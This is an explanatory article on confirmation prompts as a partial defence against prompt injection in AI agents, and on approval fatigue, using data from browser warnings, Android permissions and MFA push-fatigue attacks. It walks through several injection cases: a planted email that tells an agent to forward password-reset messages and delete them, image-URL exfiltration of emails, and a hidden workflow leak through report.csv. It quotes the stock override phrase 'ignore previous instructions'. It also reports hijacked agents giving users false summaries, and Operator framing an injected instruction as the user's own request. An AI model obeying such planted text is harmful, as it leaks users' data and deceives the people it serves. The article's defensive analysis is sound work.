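# Human confirmation prompts and approval fatigue in AI agents exposed to prompt injection

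## Why agents ask before they act

A confirmation prompt is a request that a person approve or reject a specific action before an AI agent takes it. Developers put these prompts into agents that shop, send mail, edit files or log in to accounts for their users, largely because text that an agent reads while working can change what it does next. If that text misdirects the agent, the person can reject the resulting action.

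An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a mail account or a command line, over several steps. The model only produces text. Surrounding software, often called a harness, finds tool calls in that text (open the inbox, click this button), carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input for the next step. This repeats until the task is finished. Because the harness carries out these calls, an agent that misreads a web page may send money rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would.

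### One stream of text

After a few steps, the model's input holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever pages, emails and files the tools have returned. All of it arrives as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (simonw, 2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that models follow instructions wherever they find them and cannot reliably rank them by origin. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that an agent will read, to try to make it act against its user's wishes. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early demonstration against Bing's GPT-4 chat, showed that the attacker needs no access to the system and can simply plant the text where the model is likely to retrieve it.

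Older software largely solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which mark the form's contents as data so that the database engine can never execute them. Language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or wrap outside text in markers. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow commands hidden in the outside text.

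Injections already appear on ordinary websites, though most are crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two internet-scanning services and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Many contain only an instruction to ignore previous instructions and print random numbers or tell a story. When the researchers had 13 models summarise such pages, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. Attacks written for a particular target succeed more often. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, disguised as a colleague's follow-up on restructuring papers, that worked against ChatGPT half the time when outside researchers tested it in 2025. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

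### A summary of the inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail. The model responds with a tool call, and the harness fetches twelve unread messages. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth is from a stranger writing to the assistant instead of the user. The stranger claims that the user wants password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. Willison's newsletter includes a version of this message.

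All twelve messages are now in the model's input, below the user's request. A robust model reports that one email contains a suspicious request and continues with its task. A model that treats the stranger's text as part of its job produces a call to search for password reset messages, then a call to forward one. Anyone who has a reset message can usually choose a new password, so the attacker needs only one forwarded email.

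At this point the confirmation prompt appears, showing the recipient and the message, with options to approve or reject. The user asked for a summary, so a forward to an unknown address ought to look odd. If the user rejects it, the reset message is not forwarded.

Developers treat this as a realistic case. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google security tests with nearly the same set-up. The user asks for a summary of an email written to make the model send out secrets, and the attack fails if the model returns a plain summary. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a planted email that led OpenAI's browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

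The agent searched for reset messages without a confirmation prompt, but sending triggered one. Developers reserve confirmation for sensitive actions, such as paying, sending, deleting and logging in, whose effects outside the agent's session are damaging or hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse them and by how much damage a wrong one does. Reading mail is low-risk on both measures, so agents do it without asking.

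What triggers the prompt also matters. Amazon Web Services' *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* describes a confirmation step that developers can add before a chosen function runs, and presents it as a protection against injections. OpenAI instead trained the model behind ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A check in the surrounding software runs regardless of what the model has read, whereas an injection that redirects the task of a model trained to ask might also stop it from asking.

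### What the prompt cannot reach

A hijacked agent can do harm without sending anything. The stranger's email might instead have asked the assistant to leave out a warning from the bank, or to describe an invoice as already approved. The user would then get a false summary, and no prompt would appear, because writing a summary is not a sensitive action. People are poor at noticing such deception. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic jobs, such as picking the best candidate from a set of CVs, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Among those who had seen only a one-time disclaimer, 8.6% reported anything unusual. A dialog that interrupted participants when the output looked suspicious raised the figure to 25%.

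Harm can also come from steps that nobody thought to classify as sensitive, such as loading an image. A web address can contain data, so a request for an image can send private text to whoever runs the server. The security firm PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* demonstrates this on a real mail assistant. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and a planted message redirected the assistant. The contents of other emails leaked when the user's browser loaded an image in the reply, and the user was never asked to approve anything. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly, and OpenAI later fixed a similar one that PromptArmor reported in *Codex for everything exfiltrates connected data*.

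OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company's agents don't ask before loading every page or image because frequent warnings can train people to click through them. Instead, an agent loads an address automatically if an independent web index has already recorded it as public, since such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If the address is unknown, the agent warns the user or tries another route. The list of sensitive actions is therefore always a compromise, because a longer list catches more leaks like Superhuman's but also wears out the person who has to answer.

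Some harms come from a combination of steps rather than any single one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the file name is unremarkable, and the prompt doesn't show the user what the file contains.

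### Three jobs for one dialog

In the inbox example, the confirmation prompt stops a hijacked action. Developers also rely on it to catch the agent's own mistakes and record the user's consent.

Confirmation prompts are also meant to guard against mistakes that involve no attacker. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent lists user confirmations as a safeguard against injections and, separately, against errors such as buying the wrong product. Google's security researchers, whom Willison quotes, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email Mike about a project update when the address book has more than one Mike. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions does not resolve this ambiguity.

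Consent is a separate reason to ask, and it can apply even when the agent is doing the right thing. A user who has asked for a train ticket may still want to see the price before paying, and a company may want evidence that a person agreed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a common pattern in current products: agents pause before consequential actions and resume "only on the basis of an explicit, recorded decision". A careless click produces the same record as a careful one, so prompts can continue to document consent long after users have stopped catching problems. If the user approves the password reset without checking it, the log will still show that the user authorised it.

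### Why people approve the wrong thing

A user might approve the forwarding request out of fatigue. The agent may have already asked thirty times that morning, and since all thirty requests were fine, the user no longer reads them. Approval fatigue is this decline in attention, which leads people to approve frequent requests without examining them. According to the Singapore Consensus, Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, named it as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

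A user might read every word of a prompt and still be unable to judge the request. An address may look like a support desk's, for example, but even a well-rested user may not know whether it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, distinguishes this lack of information from fatigue. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without prompts, typically to avoid frequent requests. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

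Hossain and colleagues measured how missing information affects approval decisions. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's stated rules. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the bad requests, while those who saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Both groups answered the same number of prompts, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the gap. Each group had only 20 people, and far fewer than half of the requests real users see are bad, so the size of the effect outside the study is unknown.

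Users may also show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion because a machine made it. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people who use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. In the inbox case, the user notices the odd address but assumes the agent has a good reason to write to it. This can happen at the first prompt, whereas fatigue develops through repetition.

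In practice, the causes reinforce each other. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular AI users, some of whom said they checked closely at first and then checked less once the system had proved reliable. In the programming experiment that followed, the 36 participants often missed silent defects in an agent's code while feeling highly confident, but they readily found visible failures. A message sent because of a prompt injection resembles a silent defect, since no error appears on the screen.

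The distinction matters because fixing one cause can make another worse. Fewer prompts help a tired user but not one who doesn't know whose address a prompt shows. More detail helps the uninformed user but slows decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision time rose from 16.3 seconds with the short description to 38.6 seconds with the full log. Better evidence may not help a user who defers to the agent.

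### A stopgap

Robert Brennan of OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, calls confirmation prompts a "stopgap". In *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (2025), Brennan argues that constant confirmation is tedious, defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and adds little security because engineers "blindly hit 'yes'". More basically, the term fits because a prompt can limit the harm from an injection but doesn't make the model less vulnerable to the next one. Suppose a stranger's email gets an agent to try to forward a message while summarizing the inbox, and the user refuses. The model hasn't changed and the email is still there, so tomorrow's summary may produce the same attempt.

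Confirmation prompts can still be worth using as a stopgap. They could stay in place for a very long time if their benefits continue to outweigh their drawbacks, because prompt injection may never be fully fixed. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, preferably with fixed rules outside the model. OpenAI likewise wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

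Each confirmation prompt stops fewer attacks as the model gets better at resisting injection. Suppose an attacker is behind one in a thousand of the emails an agent tries to send, and users reject half of those. Stopping one malicious email then takes two thousand prompts. If better training cuts the attacker's share to one in ten thousand and users stay just as alert, it takes twenty thousand prompts, each as disruptive as before. A developer who counts only attacks therefore has more reason to remove the prompts as the model improves, but that count omits ordinary mistakes that prompts can also catch, such as an email to the wrong Mike.

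## Confirmation as a launch safeguard in OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, to US Pro subscribers in January 2025. Its model received a screenshot of a page, chose where to click or what to type, and then received a new screenshot. This let it use almost any shopping or email site that a person could. OpenAI trained it to ask the user for confirmation before the riskier steps.

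OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, explains how the company chose those steps and how it tested whether the agent asked for confirmation. OpenAI has replaced the model several times since, so the figures are now mainly useful as a record of what a developer measured when the practice was new.

### Sorting tasks and actions

OpenAI first separated tasks, the things a user wants done, such as buying shoes, from actions, the steps an agent takes to do them, such as searching for shoes, opening the checkout page and paying. It then rated both by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Paying for the wrong shoes frustrates the user and takes time to put right, so Operator had to ask before paying. It also had to ask before sending emails or deleting calendar events. In a few cases, such as buying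 or selling stocks, OpenAI considered the risk too great even with a confirmation prompt and had Operator refuse the whole task.

OpenAI designed the confirmation prompts mainly to catch the model's own mistakes. OpenAI relied first on training and a separate monitoring model to defend against prompt injection, with the prompts as a further obstacle.

### Asking, handing over, watching and refusing

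Operator asked the user for confirmation in the chat before it sent an email or placed an order. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants a password reset for an account. Operator drafts the email, says the draft is ready, and asks whether to send it. The model writes this question, so a user who doesn't look at the draft in the browser relies on the model's description of its own work.

Operator asked the user to take over the browser for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). OpenAI promised in its launch post, *Introducing Operator* (2025), that Operator would take no screenshots of what the user typed in this "takeover mode". This keeps the password away from the model, but once the user has logged in, the agent can act inside the account, and so can an attacker who hijacks the agent.

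Watch mode was meant to cover some of that remaining risk. On email sites and other sensitive pages, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and stayed paused until they came back. OpenAI wanted someone there to catch mistakes as they happened. The software could detect whether the user was present, but not whether they were following what the agent did.

Operator also declined some tasks outright, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as judging a job application. On a set of artificial test cases, it refused 94% of the tasks it should have.

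Futurism wrote that the requests for passwords were one reason Operator felt less seamless than people had hoped. It also quoted a Reddit user with nearly the opposite complaint, that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

### Thirteen mistakes in a hundred tasks

OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email chores. The model made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong recipient, ordered the wrong food, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and twice removed labels from a whole batch of emails.

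OpenAI says confirmations reduce the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. The figure may be related to another of its tests, in which Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time that it should have, across 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. This rate, called confirmation recall, means Operator skipped about one in twelve necessary prompts.

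Suppose Operator also asked for confirmation before 92% of its harmful mistakes. To reduce the number of those mistakes by 90%, users would have to reject about 98% of the ones they were shown (0.90 divided by 0.92). That may be realistic for a food order with the wrong dish, but it is less realistic for a medication reminder with the wrong date, which looks fine unless the user checks the date. If users rejected only half of the mistakes they were shown, the number of harmful mistakes would fall by 46%.

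Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary prompts. An agent that asked for confirmation before every click would have 100% recall, but its user would probably stop reading the prompts within minutes.

### Known attacks and false alarms

OpenAI tested the model on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had succeeded against earlier versions. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Cautionary instructions alone lowered this to 47%, and the final model, after training, was susceptible to 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one truly concerning. But the set was small and included only attacks OpenAI already knew about, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

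In one example that OpenAI presents as a success, an injection affects the wording of the confirmation prompt. The user asks Operator to check email, and the inbox contains a message telling Operator to fill in a survey. Instead of opening the survey link, Operator tells the user about an email "from you" with a survey "that you requested me to complete", and asks whether to proceed. Operator asks for confirmation, as OpenAI intended, but its question presents the email's instruction as the user's own request, and a user in a hurry might well approve it.

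The separate monitor examined the screen for signs of injection and paused the task if it found any. It caught 76 of 77 attempts that OpenAI had collected from testers attacking the product. OpenAI could also update the monitor quickly. After one testing session, the company raised the share of injection attempts it caught from 79% to 99% in a day.

During normal use, the monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 screens, or about one in 300. This error rate is low, but real attacks are also rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would produce about 34 false alarms for every real one. After each alarm, the user had to decide whether the task should continue, so the automated defence still relied on the decisions of people who had often seen mostly false alarms.

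OpenAI described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps for potential attackers", and didn't claim that confirmations would stop a determined one. In May 2025 it moved Operator to its newer o3 model, and in an addendum OpenAI (2025) called the monitor the "primary layer of defense". In testing, the new model asked for confirmation 94% of the time overall and before every financial transaction. Susceptibility on the injection scenarios fell from 23% with the previous model to 20%, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios.

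### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent took over Operator's role in July 2025. It could also run code on a command line and read from connected services such as Google Drive, so a successful injection could reach more of a user's data. OpenAI kept the confirmation prompts and reported a recall of 91.0% for them. It said this was an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the test. The two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1% in the same comparison, so overall recall had barely changed.

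Results were better for the actions that OpenAI considered critical. In the company's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, every change to permissions (on a shared document, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

Its resistance to injection varied more by type of attack. In the visual browser, which works from screenshots as Operator did, the model ignored 95% of the irrelevant instructions found during attack testing. It resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation. When the agent had to fetch the sensitive data first, resistance fell to 67%, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the monitors and other safeguards used in the product.

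OpenAI also kept watch mode. When a user logged the visual browser in to an email or bank account, the agent required the user to supervise the rest of the task. But the company said it "may revisit this in the future", depending on its other safeguards and on what it learned from real use. It said similar things about two other restrictions, which limited the command line's network access and turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an injection couldn't leak it.

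### What recall leaves out

These recall tests measured only whether the agent asked for confirmation, so the 91% would be the same if users approved every request without reading it. A later experiment with 1,053 testers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, examined how often people reject a dangerous request.

OpenAI also measured recall on ordinary tasks, where no attacker was trying to prevent the confirmation prompt. An attacker might use an injection to stop a model from asking for confirmation as it was trained to, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed or by splitting a leak into steps that don't look like sending anything.

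The published figures can't be multiplied together to estimate the remaining risk. The model failed to stop 33% of data-theft attacks, and the agent failed to ask for confirmation in 9% of cases. Multiplying these gives a 3% success rate for attacks, but that would be correct only if a hijacked agent asked as often as a normal one and users rejected every malicious request they saw. OpenAI tested neither assumption. It did treat a missing confirmation prompt as a risk, and listed watch mode as one of the safeguards against it.

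### What the agents confirm in 2026

OpenAI's later models receive their confirmation rules as text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the company trains the model to follow a general policy on high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can adjust. In ChatGPT, OpenAI includes the confirmation policy in the model's instructions, so it can quickly tighten the rules when it finds a problem, or loosen them, without training a new model.

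Recall has stayed close to Operator's level, although the tests may not be directly comparable. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 asked for confirmation before all financial transactions, 98% of high-stakes messages and 94% of actions in the general category. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the three new models scored 93% or 94% in the general category and at least 98% in the other two.

The rules have changed more. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers building their own agents on the company's models, recommended the following:

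| Action | Operator, January 2025 | Developer guide, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a payment | Agent asks first | Agent asks first |
| Sending a message | Agent asks first | Agent asks first |
| Deleting data | Agent asks first | Agent asks first |
| Solving a CAPTCHA | User takes over | Agent asks first |
| Logging in to a site | User takes over | Agent proceeds if the user's request clearly allows it |
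| Entering payment details | User takes over | Agent proceeds if the user has approved that specific use |

Payments, messages and deletions still require approval at the moment they happen. The rules have been relaxed most clearly for logins. If a user writes "log in to my airline account and check me in", the agent can treat that sentence as permission and proceed without another prompt. Permission must come from the user's own instructions, not from a web page that claims the user has agreed. Under the guide, the agent hands control to the user in only a few cases, such as the last step of a password change or a browser's warning about an unsafe site.

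OpenAI also advises developers to have the agent do all the work it can do safely first, then ask for confirmation immediately before the risky action. The agent can combine several risky actions in one prompt only if they are clearly defined and about to happen. The prompt should explain the risk and what the agent will do with the user's data. This approach should reduce interruptions without hiding what the user is approving, but a careless user could approve several mistakes at once in a combined prompt.

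ChatGPT agent itself remained stricter about logins. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still told users to take over the browser to log in. It also listed confirmations for high-impact actions and watch mode on certain sites, which the company had said nearly a year earlier it might revisit. But the browser keeps its cookies between sessions, so once a user has logged in, later tasks may start with the account already open.

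The newer ChatGPT Work follows a similar pattern. Foma (2026), a blog written by an AI agent, quotes August release notes in which OpenAI promises confirmation before "consequential actions, such as completing a reservation or payment". The user or a password manager fills in the login, so the model never sees the password. But the session can stay open for later tasks, which gives the user fewer chances to notice that an agent is about to work inside an account.

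### With and without a confirmation policy

A test from September 2026 comes closer to measuring how much harm confirmation prevents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes running the company's models through simulated office work in email, messaging, sales and other software, with and without the confirmation policy. The tasks contained deliberate traps, including ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the rate of unwanted outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship model, and for GPT-6 Astra.

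| Test | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented about 108 unwanted outcomes per thousand tasks with Sol but only 4 with Astra, the newer model. If the two models asked for confirmation equally often, each prompt prevented about 27 times as many unwanted outcomes with Sol as with Astra. Better training had removed most of the ordinary mistakes that prompts can also catch. Astra also resisted injections better. In a test of 1,810 attacks from the security testing company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol.

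The factor of 27 is only a rough guide, because OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts each model produced or how they were answered in the tests. The tasks were also harder than normal work. Payments remain a partial exception, since the policy still reduced Astra's unauthorized transactions by more than a third. A developer who looked only at the overall rate could easily remove a prompt that was still useful at checkout.

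On the basis of the better alignment results, OpenAI told customers in the launch post that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Astra doesn't always interrupt less, though. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that the model is more likely to stop and ask a question when the answer could change the result, even if the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. Answering such a question gives Astra information rather than permission, but it still takes the user's attention.

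Later in September, OpenAI used Astra to power "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and handle email, shopping and recurring work. Watch mode would defeat much of the purpose of dots, which are supposed to keep working while the user is away. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them, and revised it after human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and sought approval. The revision fixed these problems in the scenarios that OpenAI retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask for approval.

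OpenAI also sent dots 16,600 malicious emails mixed in with ordinary ones. The model that wrote the attacks had access to the confirmation policy, but none of the attacks succeeded. In the records OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly held back from the risky action and notified or asked the user. A second model called Auto-review can now do the checking for some actions in dots and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

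According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, dots can buy things with payment tokens that hide the user's card from them, but the user must still pass a Face ID check for every purchase. A face scan is better evidence than a click that the right person approved the payment, but that person may not have read the order.

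## What repetition did to security warnings in browsers and phones

Browsers and phones prompted people to approve risky steps long before AI agents did. Users had to decide whether to continue when a website had a faulty certificate, an app requested microphone access, or someone logged in from a new device. Security researchers studied these prompts for years and found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and that the warning's design makes a large difference.

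### Twenty-five million browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed 25,405,944 warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share their data. Malware warnings appeared for sites that Google listed as spreading malicious software, and phishing warnings for sites listed as tricking visitors. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm that it had reached the real site. Users could leave or click through to the page.

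| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The 70.2% includes clicks through false alarms, so it doesn't measure how many Chrome users fell for an attack. An SSL warning can appear because someone is intercepting the connection or because the server is badly configured. Earlier research cited by Akhawe and Felt found false alarms caused by bad configuration on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites. Many people who clicked through were probably right to do so, but Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which warnings were real.

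False alarms still do harm, because users learn from each one that they can ignore the warning. One click removes the warning and lets them see the page they wanted, and usually nothing bad happens afterwards. If they leave instead, they don't get to see the page.

The timing of the clicks fits this explanation. The most common SSL warning in Chrome, for a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust, made up 56% of the total. Users clicked through 81.8% of these warnings, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6%. Users clicked through 57.4% of them, with about half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue. They also noted that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, so frequency may not be the whole reason.

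### Android's list of permissions

Android phones at the time listed an app's permissions, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, before installing it. Google showed the list then, rather than while people were using the app, because it feared that too many prompts would lead people to say OK to all of them.

Most Android users ignored the permissions list, which about 90% of apps showed when they were installed. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and interviewed another 25, watching them install apps. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed something. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said, unprompted, that they used to read it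 but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps requesting her location, but so many did that she stopped caring.

People who read the list didn't always understand it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, although about half of all answers were at least partly right. The permission for making phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. In the interviews, nine of 25 participants correctly answered whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

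The list did stop some installations. Five of the 25 could describe a time when permissions had put them off an app, though two of the five understood few or none of the permissions they were later asked to explain. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carried no clear risk, so that the remaining warnings would mean more.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. On the usual account, the brain compares what it sees with a memory of earlier encounters and responds less if the two match. People do not decide to stop paying attention, so telling them to be careful may not prevent habituation.

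Habituation also starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres fell sharply after the second exposure and kept falling after that. It fell less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether the effect lasted beyond one session. On five consecutive days, 15 people lay in a scanner and viewed 260 images a day, 160 of them warnings. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half varied by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or zooming in. New images each day let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness. Attention to the warnings fell over the week despite partly recovering overnight, and the changing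 warnings held attention better.

People in a scanner have nothing to lose by ignoring a warning, so the team also ran a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to install and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time, or sell their browsing data. Everyone had to pass a quiz on these rules first.

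The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Even so, the catch rate (the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer rejects) fell from 87% to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same. It fell from 87% to 76% among those who saw 16 changing designs. By the end, students who saw the changing designs accepted 24% of risky apps, compared with 45% for those who saw the same design, so changing the design prevented nearly half of the mistakes.

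The students knew which requests to refuse, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the decline. But none of the risky apps did any harm, so some students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation but argue that habituation still played a key part, since both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the changing designs worked better. The experiment was also artificial, because about 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. In ordinary use people would see a far smaller share and would have even less reason to keep checking.

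### Asking until someone says yes

Attackers can create the repetition themselves. Many companies protect accounts by sending a notification to the user's phone after someone enters the right password, and the user taps "approve" to finish logging in. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger this notification as often as they like.

An attacker got into Uber this way in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web, and then repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login, and eventually the contractor accepted one. From there the attacker reached other employees' accounts and gained higher-level access to tools including Slack and Google's office software.

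A month later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described the technique in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022). An attacker can send hundreds of requests in a short time. Some people approve one by accident or to make the notifications stop, and others assume that one must be genuine. Unlike a click on a browser warning, the approval helps the user get back to what they were doing only by ending the interruption.

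Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported Microsoft studies in which about 1% of users accepted a simple approval request on the first try, before repeated requests could wear them down. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 stolen passwords could expect about ten successful logins by sending one request to each account.

Microsoft responded with number matching, in which the login screen shows a two-digit number that the user has to type into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so an absent-minded tap no longer lets the attacker in. Weinert wrote that number matching, combined with showing the app and the login's location, eliminated fatigue attacks in the company's studies of live customer environments. Microsoft turned on number matching for all Authenticator push notifications starting May 8, 2023, according to *How number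 matching works in multifactor authentication push notifications for Authenticator*.

Typing the number seems to matter, because people have to look at a number to type it but can confirm a match without looking. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare and Confirm Method* (2025), participants only had to compare a code on two screens and confirm that it matched. Over 24 trials that mixed real and fraudulent login attempts, they approved more than 95% of the genuine ones but spotted only about half of the fraudulent ones.

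Attackers can still get past number matching by sending the victim the number in a separate message and persuading them to enter it. CISA considers it an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods. Microsoft later stopped sending phone notifications for risky-looking logins, so the user has to open the app to find the request, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks* describes. Microsoft said this had prevented more than 6 million notifications.

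### Warnings that people heeded

Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can be effective, because most users heeded five of the six warnings they studied. More than nine in ten Firefox users who saw a malware warning stayed away from the site.

Unlike SSL warnings, malware and phishing warnings were almost never wrong. Credibility may also explain why Chrome's malware click-through rate varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, Chrome warned about the whole page, while Firefox blocked the advertisement without showing a warning. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users sometimes dismissed the warning because they trusted the site.

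Warning design also mattered in laboratory studies. In one that Akhawe and Felt summarise, Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. Firefox's warning interrupted users, and nobody who saw it gave away their details. Internet Explorer's interrupting warning failed 45% of the time, and its passive warning failed 90% of the time.

Requiring more clicks to get past a warning didn't seem to help. Chrome users got past malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one. Of the Firefox users who took the first two steps past an SSL warning, about 85% also took the third. People seem to decide once and then click through the remaining steps.

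The placement of the information mattered more. Chrome named the specific SSL error in the main warning, and click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between the most and least ignored errors. Firefox listed the errors in a second dialog, after most people had already decided whether to proceed, and the type of error made little difference. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened the technical details.

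Asking less often may also have made Firefox users more likely to heed warnings. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. But part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates comes from Chrome counting these repeat decisions. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate and visits another such site nine times. Chrome would record a click-through rate of 90% and Firefox 50% for the same behaviour. Chrome also gave users no way past certificate errors on some important sites, which removed cases where they might have chosen to turn back. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

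Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. The researchers took Linux users to be more technical on average than Windows users. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. This is a bad sign for coding agents, whose developers might hope that programmers will review requests more carefully than other people.

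### From warnings to agents

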